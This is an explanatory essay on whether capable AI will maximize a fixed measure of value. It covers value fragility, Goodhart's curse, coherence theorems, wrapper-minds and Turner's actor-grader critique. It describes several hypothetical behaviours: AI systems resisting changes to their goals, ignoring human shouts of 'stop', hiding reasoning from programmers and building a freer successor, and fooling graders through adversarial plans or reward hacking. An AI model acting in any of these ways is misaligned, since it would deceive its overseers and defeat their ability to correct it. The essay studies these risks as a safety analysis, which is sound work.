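# Will advanced AI maximize a fixed measure of value?

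## What maximizing a fixed evaluator means, and where the fragility argument assumes it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Nobody can write down everything people want, so developers train systems to do well on stand-ins, such as human ratings of a chatbot's answers or a set of tests that a program has to pass. One of the oldest worries in the field, called value fragility, is that if a very capable system strongly optimizes for slightly wrong values, nearly everything of value would be lost.

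How seriously to take the fragility argument depends a good deal on how the AI makes decisions. In the classic picture, the AI considers an enormous number of possible plans, scores each one, and carries out the plan with the highest score, however odd it is. Some researchers expect capable AI to end up working this way, while others think nobody is likely to build such an AI.

### The argument of "Value is Fragile"

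The usual source for the worry is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The essay argues that any future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky would count a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures nobody today could understand as a good outcome, but he predicts that without that inheritance the future would be dull.

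The argument runs roughly as follows. Human values came from a particular evolutionary history, and other minds will not arrive at them automatically. These values have many separate dimensions, and losing just one is, in some cases, enough to ruin the result. So a powerful mind with all but one piece of human value could still produce a future that people would find worthless.

In the best-known example, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all of human morality but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience". A second mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A third has everything except the value people place on conscious experience, so it makes real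 discoveries but no one is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not quite sure this last case is possible. A companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness among the few qualities whose loss would each destroy most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky holds that more than one possible "single blow" would be fatal, but not that every error would be. He openly leaves the support for his conclusion to years of earlier posts, so the essay is a poor place to look for a proof.

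The boredom case shows most clearly where a slightly wrong value leads to a worthless future. If a mind loses its dislike of repetition, it no longer objects to repetition, but that doesn't mean it will repeat one experience forever. A person who would happily eat the same breakfast every day still eats other things when the shop runs out or a friend is cooking. The mind will repeat one experience forever only if it ranks all the experiences it could bring about and keeps producing the top one because nothing else ever scores higher.

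The essay introduces this step almost in passing, while answering the objection that boredom must be universal. On that view, boredom evolved in humans because it was useful, and any mind without it would fail to thrive and die out. Yudkowsky replies that the vast majority of possible "expected utility maximizers" would explore only as much as increases expected utility, and would spend most of their time on the best option found so far. The worthless future therefore comes from the combination of a missing value and a maximizer, which is why Joe Carlsmith, a later commentator, states the lesson as one about *extreme* optimization.

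The essay also makes an argument about who or what steers the future, which doesn't require a maximizer. Yudkowsky argues that valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them, so a future in which nothing with human values has any influence has no particular reason to be good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from a similar view, that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value, but warns against quickly inferring that we are unlikely to reach one. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because designers were aiming at flight. The chance of hitting a narrow target therefore depends heavily on what is aiming at it, and how.

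### Ten thousand plans

An *evaluator* is anything that scores a plan, an action or an outcome. It can be inside the AI, as part of how it decides, or outside it, like a test suite or a human judge. A *utility function* is an evaluator that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that is unsure what will happen compares its options by their expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the textbook version of such an agent. The agent has a model of how the world responds to its actions and a utility function over whole courses of events, and it adopts the rule for acting with the highest expected utility. Mathematicians write this last step, also called "hard maximization", as *argmax*, meaning the option at which a function reaches its maximum.

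A *proxy* is a score that tracks what people want in ordinary cases but not in some others. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Sven Neth, 2026) gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research.

Now suppose an AI has 10,000 possible plans. For 9,999 of them, the score equals the plan's true value, and those values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining plan scores 50 but is worth −1,000. It may trick the evaluator, or it may be so unlike anything the designers considered that its score is meaningless.

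This proxy is very accurate by everyday standards. It is exactly right on 99.99 percent of plans and overstates true value by about a tenth of a point on average. An inspector who checks 100 plans at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the bad one. If the AI picks a plan uniformly at random, it gets a true value of about 4.9 on average and picks the disaster once in 10,000 times. If it instead uses argmax with the same evaluator, it picks the disaster every time.

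Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result of this kind. Their simplest model has a finite set of world states, a human value function that scores each state from 0 to 1, and an AI whose value function can differ from the human one on at most a fixed share of the states. They call the AI's function catastrophic if human value falls to the lowest available level as the AI's power to optimize grows without limit. If the human function gives no state a perfect score, one disagreement is enough to make the AI's function catastrophic. The proof uses an AI function that gives the worst state the top score and matches the human function everywhere else. They illustrate this with a railway junction that has two switches and therefore four settings. The human values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that makes two trains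 collide, 0. The AI's function matches these values on the three safe settings but gives the collision 1.0. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so testing strictly enough to rule out a single wrong value soon becomes impractical.

The result is weaker if people count many states as perfect, because a catastrophic function then has to get all of those wrong too. With 999 perfect states out of 10,000, it must mis-score at least 1,000. Cross and colleagues also point out that they have shown only that such functions exist. Estimating how likely training is to produce one would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training yields, which their model doesn't include. The example of the 10,000 plans has the same limitation, because it stipulates that the bad plan is on the list.

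### Why errors collect at the top

In general, we should expect mistakes among the highest scorers. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when their estimates are unbiased. Picking the highest estimate favours options that happened to be overestimated.

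The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook case in which every option is worth zero and the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 with three options and by about 2 with thirty. The effect is also worse when some estimates are less accurate than others. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky considers five actions worth 10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2, and five actions worth −20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Whoever picks the action with the highest estimate will probably get one worth −20, because the estimates for those actions vary much more.

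Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about which values are plausible, which lowers surprisingly high estimates. That would work on the 10,000 plans if the AI knew that true values stop at 10, since it would then distrust a score of 50. *Goodhart's Curse* objects that the prior can also contain errors, and a wide enough search will find them. The name combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The combined claim is that a powerful optimizer of a proxy will tend, even without malice, to choose options whose proxy score exceeds their true value, because very high scores are unusually common among those options.

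The extent of the curse is much less clear than the slogan suggests. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which it applies, and he gives a case where it does little harm. If true value and score follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable bell curve) with a positive correlation, the option with the highest score will probably have a very high true value, though lower than its score.

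Neth works through a milder failure, which resembles the boredom case in that the proxy leaves out a whole dimension of value. True value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best balance has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness pushes x to about 4.25 and y to zero, for a total of 4.25. That is worse for someone who started with 3 of each and slightly better for someone who started with 2 of each. Fully maximizing happiness and ignoring beauty still yields nearly two thirds of the best attainable value. For a missing value to make the future worthless, either the other values must depend on it, as Yudkowsky thinks they depend on consciousness and boredom, or the neglected quantity must be able to fall very far.

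### Four assumptions in one

"The AI maximizes a fixed measure" packs together four assumptions:

1. The AI has one evaluator.
2. The evaluator stays fixed.
3. The AI searches a very wide space of plans against it.
4. The AI takes the top scorer.

Each of these can be false while the others are true.

An AI whose decisions result from several partly conflicting influences has no single ranking of plans. Suppose a second evaluator, built separately, correctly scores the bad plan at −1,000, and the AI uses the average of the two scores. The bad plan's score drops to −475, and the AI does not choose it. If both evaluators make the same mistake, averaging does not help. Pessimists do not necessarily assume a single evaluator from the start. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess"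 with no clearly separate goal. Soares thinks the final behaviour depends on how such a mind resolves its internal tensions over time, which would mean that a single evaluator emerges late, if at all.

People often notice that a score is producing bad results and change it, so the evaluator may not stay fixed. That helps if the first mistake is survivable and the AI does not prevent the change. But an AI that keeps learning about human values may still have a fixed evaluator in the sense that matters. *Goodhart's Curse* separates the AI's current estimate of what is good, which can change as it learns, from the formal target being estimated, which can stay the same. In one of its scenarios, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence and holds back. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain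 that giving everyone heroin would best satisfy the target, because that is what brains "maximally want". It then no longer treats shouts of "stop" as evidence.

The risk of choosing the disaster also depends on how widely the AI searches. Levine considers it a serious drawback of the textbook agent that it needs unlimited computing power to compare an exponentially large number of possible futures. No real system can do that. An AI that draws only 10 of the 10,000 plans at random and takes the best of them chooses the disaster once in a thousand decisions, and otherwise gets a plan worth about 9. If it draws 1,000, it chooses the disaster one time in ten. An AI that only considers plans resembling what people do may never generate the bad one. But a search can be wide without checking plans one by one. *Goodhart's Curse* notes that a method that improves a plan in small steps, each towards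 a higher score, is also selecting from a large space and will also move towards errors.

Finally, an AI could search widely and still not choose the highest-scoring option. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of options drawn from a trusted source.

Dropping one of the four does not make an AI safe. Even if an evaluator changes every week, the option it scores highest this week can still be disastrous. Separating the four shows which one an objection challenges. For example, evidence that an AI's motives are a jumble counts against the single evaluator but doesn't settle how widely the AI searches.

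### Being scored and pursuing the score

Developers do train AI against scores, which causes much of the confusion in the debate. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things, a grader scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Levine warns that the trained system often does not have the score as its goal, especially when it meets situations unlike those in training. *Value is Fragile* relies on the same distinction between what a process selects for and what the result wants when it discusses evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced creatures who want novelty for its own sake.

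In the example of the 10,000 plans, suppose the system tries a few hundred during training and never happens on the bad one, so every rewarded plan has an accurate score. This training could produce a system that has only acquired habits that yield plans worth 9 or 10, and contains nothing that represents the score. It could also produce one that has learned to predict the grader's scores and look for whatever scores highest. The two might behave identically during training. If each then chooses from the full list, the score-seeking system takes the plan worth −1,000, while the system with good habits has no particular reason to.

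Training can still go wrong without any score-seeking inside the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model rewarded both for correct answers and for using the required format. The problems are too hard for it but the format is easy, so the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible outputs. Two are reasonable and have a probability of 49 percent each. The third has a probability of 2 percent and gets the highest reward, mainly because of a spurious feature. Reward and quality are correlated across the model's ordinary output, yet training towards the reward shifts probability onto the rare output. In both cases the optimizer is the training process, which selects among behaviours,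 whereas the classic fragility argument is about an AI that selects among plans.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes *reward hacking*, in which a model does well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which a deployed model pursues goals at odds with those the training objective encoded. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the objective developers specify only approximates what they intend, and that the trained model does not exactly satisfy even that objective. Because of this second gap, a model trained on a flawed objective need not adopt it as a goal, but training on a perfect objective would not guarantee a good AI either. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular model pursues its grader's approval, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests a method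 for doing so on models deliberately trained to please a known target.

Neth's model assumes that AI systems maximize utility, but Neth notes that this assumption is controversial. There are three positions on it. The first is that capable AI will maximize, because pressure to be consistent and effective will turn whatever muddled goals it gets from training into a single ranking of outcomes, and it will pursue the top one. The second is that it will not, because training produces many influences that each apply only in some situations, and because nobody has to build an AI that aims to find whatever its evaluator scores highest. The third is that developers can build AI that optimizes enough to be useful, but not so much that errors in its score dominate the results.

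## The case that capable AI will come to maximize one fixed goal

People who expect capable AI to maximize think the muddled goals that come out of training should settle into a single fixed one. They expect a single goal because an agent whose choices conflict wastes things it cares about, so whatever makes agents more capable should also make their choices more consistent. They expect that goal to stay fixed because an agent that has a goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing it.

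### Paying to go in a circle

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and that will pay a penny for each improvement. Suppose it starts with an apple and £10. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again, but only £9.97. After 333 rounds of these swaps, it has an apple and one penny.

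No way of scoring the three foods could produce these choices. The banana would have to score higher than the apple, the carrot higher than the banana, and the apple higher than the carrot, so the apple would have to score higher than itself.

Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses money pumps to argue that circular preferences are irrational. The argument works only if the victim knows in advance which choices it will face and still ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, so an agent that loses money because a trader surprised it doesn't count.

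Writers on AI use money pumps to predict that a sufficiently capable agent will choose as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. They argue that an agent without consistent preferences can end up worse off by its own standards, and that a sufficiently capable agent won't let that happen. Bales traces the idea to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and to Yudkowsky, whose essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates it with pizza toppings. Levine gives a version that needs no foresight from the agent. Agents that pay for trades that lead back to where they started end up poorer, so competition may eliminate them over time.

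### A number for every outcome

The step from "no circles" to "maximizes expected utility" relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Take an agent that prefers a feast to a sandwich and a sandwich to nothing. A sandwich for certain is one lottery, and a 60 percent chance of a feast with a 40 percent chance of nothing is another. The theorem assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

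1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
3. *Continuity.* Some chance of a feast, short of certainty, is high enough to beat the sandwich even though the agent otherwise gets nothing. Some chance above zero is too low to beat it.
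4. *Independence.* If it prefers L to M, it also prefers a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N, whatever N is. The same holds for any other odds.

An agent that meets all four conditions has a utility function u such that it likes L at least as much as M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

Here ω ranges over the possible outcomes, and L(ω) is the probability of ω under lottery L. The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. An agent that violates any of the four conditions has no such utility function.

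For the hungry agent, we can assign a utility of 1 to the feast and 0 to getting nothing. If the agent is indifferent between a sandwich and a 70 percent chance of a feast, the sandwich has a utility of 0.7. Many of the agent's other choices follow from that number. For example, an even chance of a feast or a sandwich has an expected utility of 0.85, so the agent prefers it to an 80 percent chance of a feast, which has an expected utility of 0.8.

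A utility function is therefore a compact description of a very large number of choices. Listing an agent's preference for every pair among 1,000 outcomes takes 499,500 entries, and those outcomes can be combined into infinitely many gambles. A utility function describes all of these preferences with 1,000 numbers, one for each outcome. The agent doesn't have to store the numbers or calculate with them, and the four conditions don't restrict which numbers the outcomes get.

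Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the theorem doesn't involve trades or losses. It applies to an agent that already meets the four conditions. Showing that a capable agent will meet them because it won't throw things away takes a separate money-pump argument for each condition, and these arguments rely on assumptions that might be false. Thornley complains that writers on AI safety had for more than a decade cited theorems that supposedly proved this step too.

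### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. Whatever an agent does, some utility function makes that behaviour optimal. For example, a robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator only twitches. But a utility function over whole histories of the world could award a point each time the robot makes exactly the movement it in fact makes. The robot would then get the highest possible total and count as a perfect maximizer, although it isn't trying to do anything.

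Even the agent with the apple can count as maximizing expected utility. Bales notes that it might value a banana more than an apple at the time of the first swap, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. On this description, its preferences aren't circular and the swaps were worth the pennies it paid. Bales concludes that learning that an AI will maximize expected utility tells us nothing about what it will do unless we also know something about its utility function.

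Shah applied the point to value fragility. A utility function might give 1 to every acceptable history of the world and 0 to the rest. If someone mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which a person needlessly stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong, but the mistake can lead to nothing worse than a stubbed toe. Slight errors become dangerous when they concern something broad that the AI is pursuing, such as whether it matters that people's experiences are real. An AI doesn't acquire a broad goal like that just by being consistent.

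Defenders of the argument mostly accept Shah's reasoning but say that it misses something. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the reasoning technically sound but argues that consistency and having goals are connected in an important way. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that consistency still pushes agents towards pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replies that training supplies what the theorem leaves out. He argues that almost any training environment that grades later results will penalize strategies that end up back where they started. Such training would also remove odd preferences, such as one for having traded an apple for a banana at noon.

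This reply seems right about circles, but it changes the argument. The argument now depends on the claim that AI will come to care about results because developers reward results in training. That may well be true, but a trained system need not adopt what it was scored on as its goal, and the theorem cannot settle whether it does.

Bales gives an example of a utility function that would make the prediction alarming. It awards one point for every game of chess won, with no limit on where, when or how many. An AI with that function would have reasons to stay in existence and gather resources, because both would help it win more games. An AI that cared only about winning the present game would be equally consistent but would have much less reason to do either.

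### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own objection concerns completeness, the assumption that an agent faced with two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent may have to pick an option without either being true. Suppose someone offers a person a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and neither seems better. If the person were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but for many people it wouldn't. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. An agent with such gaps has no single ranking of its options, and no utility function can represent its preferences, because the album would have to score the same as the egg and also the same as the egg plus a dollar.

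An agent with gaps in its preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the agent has an egg and doesn't prefer it to an album, so it swaps the egg for the album. Then someone offers to give the egg back for a dollar. The agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar either, so it swaps again. It now has the egg it started with and one dollar less.

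The agent's preferences allow this sequence but don't require it. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. After turning down the egg, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. It has no objection to keeping the album, so the policy doesn't leave it worse off.

The policy also works in general, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out B for being worse than A when C was even worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have taken A in the first place. Thornley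 argues that an agent following this policy is immune to every money pump aimed at completeness. This matters for transitivity, independence and continuity too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for those conditions all assume completeness.

Defenders can fairly reply that, from the outside, an agent that remembers what it has turned down may look increasingly like one with a settled ranking. Once it has swapped the egg for the album, it behaves as if the album were worth at least as much. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave. Thornley's concern is whether the AI will really decide by maximizing expected utility, which it might not do even if it behaves as if it does.

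Shah's objection, that every agent maximizes something, is compatible with Thornley's, that some agents maximize nothing, because the two define outcomes differently. If outcomes are whole histories, down to who traded what and when, some utility function fits any agent and the theorem rules out no behavior. If outcomes are things like eggs and albums, the theorem does rule out some behavior, but a capable agent can violate its conditions without losing anything. Predicting AI behavior from the theorem requires a definition of outcomes under which the theorem rules out some behavior and capable agents lose something by violating its conditions.

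Gaps in an AI's preferences undermine the claim that a capable AI must have a single evaluator that ranks every plan, but they don't make the AI harmless. If its preferences don't rank an ordinary plan against a disastrous one, it has no reason to insist on the disastrous plan, but its preferences don't rule that plan out either.

### When is it worth being consistent?

Bales asks whether developers, or the AI itself, would bother to remove every exploitable inconsistency. The case for expecting this is that enormous effort will go into making AI capable, as people work on it, the market favours the systems that perform best, and AI helps to improve its successors. If inconsistency makes a system less competent, this effort should reduce it.

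However, an agent that violates continuity, one of the four conditions, can't be exploited in the strict sense. It might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and also a penny to avoid a 1 percent risk, a 0.01 percent risk, or any smaller risk. That may be unwise, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss. Bales imagines an AI that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would behave this way, and it isn't obvious that making it more capable would stop it.

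Successful organizations also tolerate inconsistency. Suppose a company's three-member board decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member may be consistent, yet the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies keep majority voting despite strong competition. Presumably almost nobody manages to take their money by exploiting these cycles, or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

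An AI is in a similar position. To exploit an inconsistency in its preferences, somebody has to know about it, want to use it and be able to offer the right trades. They could instead lie to the AI, or know more than it does about the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Work on making the AI consistent therefore competes with work on making it better informed. Consistency also takes computation, which Levine raises as an objection to the textbook agent.

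Bales reaches a weaker conclusion, which seems about right. The desire to avoid exploitation should push capable AI towards behaving like an expected utility maximizer, mostly in situations it often meets and where somebody could actually exploit it. How far it pushes is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent current models are.

This pressure is strongest where an AI trades repeatedly, but the fragility argument depends more on how the AI ranks possible futures for humanity. An AI that buys and sells all day will probably learn not to pay three pennies for a series of trades that leaves it with the apple it started with. Learning this doesn't give it a settled ranking of those futures, because nobody offers it a series of trades between them.

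### A goal outside the abilities

Consistent preferences can still change. A person may have consistent preferences at twenty and different, equally consistent ones at forty. The fragility argument usually assumes both that the AI's preferences are consistent at any one time and that it pursues the same goal for as long as it exists.

In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist set out the assumptions that often go with this picture. These are that the AI has one final goal, and that the goal is a fixed part of its structure, so nothing the AI learns or thinks can change it. The AI's outermost process works towards this goal and decides which abilities to use and when. Those abilities may themselves involve a lot of optimization, but they always serve the goal. *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) calls such a system a "wrapper-mind" because the goal is wrapped around everything else.

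The objection is that the wrapper doesn't make the AI more capable. An AI might be excellent at chess and have the final goal of making paperclips, but that goal doesn't help it win at chess. A general ability to plan, prove theorems or guess what people are thinking can serve many different goals. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, and they often let their goals change and are glad they did. In nostalgebraist's example, a child who loves spaceships at eight studies astronautical engineering at eighteen and by thirty is happily researching a branch of theoretical physics. A wrapper-mind with the child's goal would acquire all the adult's knowledge but use it to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

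Nostalgebraist fully accepts the fragility argument for wrapper-minds, and regards them as about the worst things that could physically exist. But other minds might be uncertain about morality, and people might be able to reason with them. So it matters a great deal whether capable AI must have a wrapper, and nostalgebraist found plenty of writing that assumed it must but little that explained why. The commenter faul sname is also puzzled, after more than a decade on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. It is easy to see why a capable agent would want resources and want to survive, but harder to see why gaining abilities should give it a single overriding purpose.

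### Why a goal might settle and stay

The traditional argument is that an agent will protect its values from change. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because a future in which he kills people is terrible by the values he has now.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that can alter itself. Suppose it wants paperclips and expects to make 1,000. If it rewrote itself to want staples, it would make 1,000 staples and perhaps 10 paperclips. It judges the change by its present goal, which gives staples no value, so it compares 10 paperclips with 1,000 and decides against the rewrite. It would also resist if somebody else tried to make the change. But it would accept the rewrite in return for 2,000 paperclips from another factory. For most goals and most changes, though, an agent achieves its present goal better by keeping it.

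Nostalgebraist agrees with all of this, but says it explains why an AI that already has a wrapper would keep it, not how the AI got the wrapper. An agent that values learning what is right, or that treats its goal as a guess about what people want, may welcome some changes to its goal. And an agent with inconsistent values may protect them without making them more consistent. Bales considers an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to drop one of these preferences, for example by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse, because it prefers C to A.

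Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to fill the gap. On his reading, Yudkowsky thinks goals become stable even if they don't start out that way, because an agent that keeps pursuing the same goals has more influence on the future than one that keeps reversing itself. Bensinger compares an agent whose goals change over time to a group of agents competing for the same resources. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the woman and the werewolf want very different things. If Alice finds a way to chain up the werewolf or cure herself, she will use it. The werewolf would do the same to her. Both want Alice to have stable goals, but they disagree about which ones.

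The two parties might also agree to merge. Suppose each has 10 units of effort a month and spends 4 undoing what the other did. If they became a single agent with a compromise goal, they would have 8 more units a month to spend on things that at least one of them wants. Bensinger thinks a takeover or a merger is the likely outcome once the parties are capable enough.

This is a better argument than the one about Gandhi because it starts with a divided agent and, if it works, shows that the agent will end up with one goal that doesn't change. But it assumes that each version of the agent cares about what happens when it isn't in charge, realizes that it will later want something else, and has some means of preventing this. People meet these conditions to some degree and yet rarely try to freeze their values. That might be because they have no way of doing it, whereas an AI is software and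 may be able to edit itself. Bales mentions this difference but doubts that we should expect AI to use that ability to freeze its values. It also matters how the conflict ends, because a merger would preserve part of what each side values and a takeover might not.

Thane Ruthenis, another defender of wrapper-minds, argues that nobody wants to swing back and forth between careers or between people to marry. In Ruthenis's view, people want to find out what they care about and then act on it, and even someone who expects a change of heart will consistently try to keep options open for later. The argument has some force, since people do try to make their lives coherent. But someone who keeps options open for a future self with different wishes is planning for their goals to change, which a wrapper-mind would never do willingly.

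Yudkowsky has sketched how an AI with muddled goals might end up with a fixed one. The system is made of neural networks, some of which modify other parts of it. Its programmers patch many kinds of misbehaviour that they notice. They stop six of the system's attempts to hide its reasoning but miss the seventh. The AI then conceals some of its progress and builds another agent that improves itself more freely. The goal that finally takes over is a stable version of some criterion that arose by accident in training. The paperclips in this story stand for whatever small, strange thing best satisfies that goal, and do not imply that anyone built the AI to run a paperclip factory.

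*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is a full-length statement of the pessimistic case. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) regard it as the closest thing to a canonical argument for AI doom, but complain that it relies on vague theory and long parables instead of evidence. The same complaint applies to the argument for settled goals, because nostalgebraist had asked for examples of natural selection or training producing a fixed goal of this kind, and the werewolf comparison does not provide one.

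In a reply to nostalgebraist, Vladimir Nesov agrees that human values are not like a wrapper-mind's goal, but thinks that an AI without a wrapper could still decide to build a machine that has one, because a single-minded maximizer would make the most efficient use of the universe. The first capable AI would then not maximize a fixed goal, but the machine it built would. However, an AI that tried this would face its own alignment problem and have the same reasons for caution that people have, since a maximizer with a slightly wrong version of the AI's values would be as dangerous to the AI as to us.

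### Consistency without a wide search

Even if both arguments succeed, and capable AI ends up with one consistent set of preferences that it protects from change, it could still consider very few plans. The theorem doesn't address how many options an agent looks for, only how it ranks the ones it considers.

If anything, a narrow search makes consistency easier. Three options make three pairs to keep consistent, while the 10,000 plans in the earlier example make almost 50 million. Bales observes that a more detailed picture of the world gives an agent's preferences more ways to go wrong, and that exact calculation becomes feasible when the agent groups possibilities into coarse categories. An AI that applied one formula to every plan would avoid contradictions however many plans it considered. But it would have had a single evaluator from the start, so showing that it had one would not require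 a money pump argument.

The theorem implies only in a weak sense that the AI will take the highest-scoring plan. A consistent agent takes whichever available option has the highest expected utility, but the utilities only summarize its preferences. If it dislikes strange plans, or cares whether people have agreed to them, its utilities already reflect that. The 10,000 plans were dangerous because the AI chose among them using a score that was wrong for one of them.

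The goal also doesn't have to be simple. Bales suggests, as one possibility among others, that AI may come to have fairly simple utility functions because these are easier to compute with. But human values would pass every test in this section if they were consistent and stable. A mind could care about novelty, honesty and good company, rank every outcome by how much of each it contained, and protect these values from change. It would then maximize a fixed goal but have no reason to replay one experience forever.

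## The case against building AI to maximize evaluations of its plans

Even if nothing pushes AI towards a single goal, developers could build it to have one. They might design an AI to search for the plan that an evaluator scores highest, and try to make the evaluator as accurate as possible. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, at first with Garrett Baker, argued that this is a mistake. Turner agrees with the pessimists that such an AI would find the errors in almost any evaluator. He concludes that people should stop trying to build this kind of AI, because an AI can be intelligent without working that way.

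### An actor and a grader

Some proposals for safe AI divide the work between an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. Suppose developers want an enormous number of diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train an actor to find plans that the grader scores highly. The problem then seems to split into building a good grader, which researchers call outer alignment, and training an actor that actually aims for high grades, which they call inner alignment.

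Turner objects that the actor can do exactly what the developers trained it to do without having diamonds as its goal. Its goal is to get high grades, and making diamonds is only one way to do that. Another is to find an *adversarial input*, here a plan that fools the grader into giving a high score. A capable actor will look for such plans, so the grader has to be able to evaluate every plan the actor can come up with without being fooled. Turner calls this arrangement *grader optimization*.

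The actor can fool the grader without tampering with it. For example, the grade could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. The actor can't tamper with Einstein, who is dead, but some plans would presumably have fooled him. Turner isn't objecting to grades in training, since an AI trained on a score won't necessarily come to want it.

Turner considers several graders and looks for a plan that would exploit each one. A panel of enhanced humans could spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce. Among the vast number of possible plans, there is probably one that would impair their thinking as they studied it and lead them to stop early and write down a huge number. A simpler grader could predict the state of the world in 100 years and count the diamonds. The actor might then arrange for many diamonds to exist briefly on that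 date, or find a plan whose results the grader predicts wrongly. The developers could tell the grader to reject anything suspicious, but then they would need a test for suspiciousness that works on every plan.

The problem is about as bad when the goal is trivial. Turner can't find a secure grader for petting dogs, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry either. Everyone knows what it means to pick five flowers, but if an AI's goal is for a person to judge that it has picked them, and it can choose any plan available in the real world, its best plan may be to fool the person. So the complexity of human values, which the fragility argument emphasizes, can't cause this particular failure.

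### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner's main illustration is a mother whose son goofs off at school, in a hypothetical where she could change what he cares about. If she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, Turner calls him *evaluation-child*. If she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, Turner calls him *value-child*.

At first both versions of the boy study, and the mother relaxes. Each day, evaluation-child imagines what his mother would think of various plans and chooses the one she would rate highest. As he gets to know her better, he learns her weaknesses. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly higher ratings to plans that take her son near the gym. So he works a little less and spends more time there.

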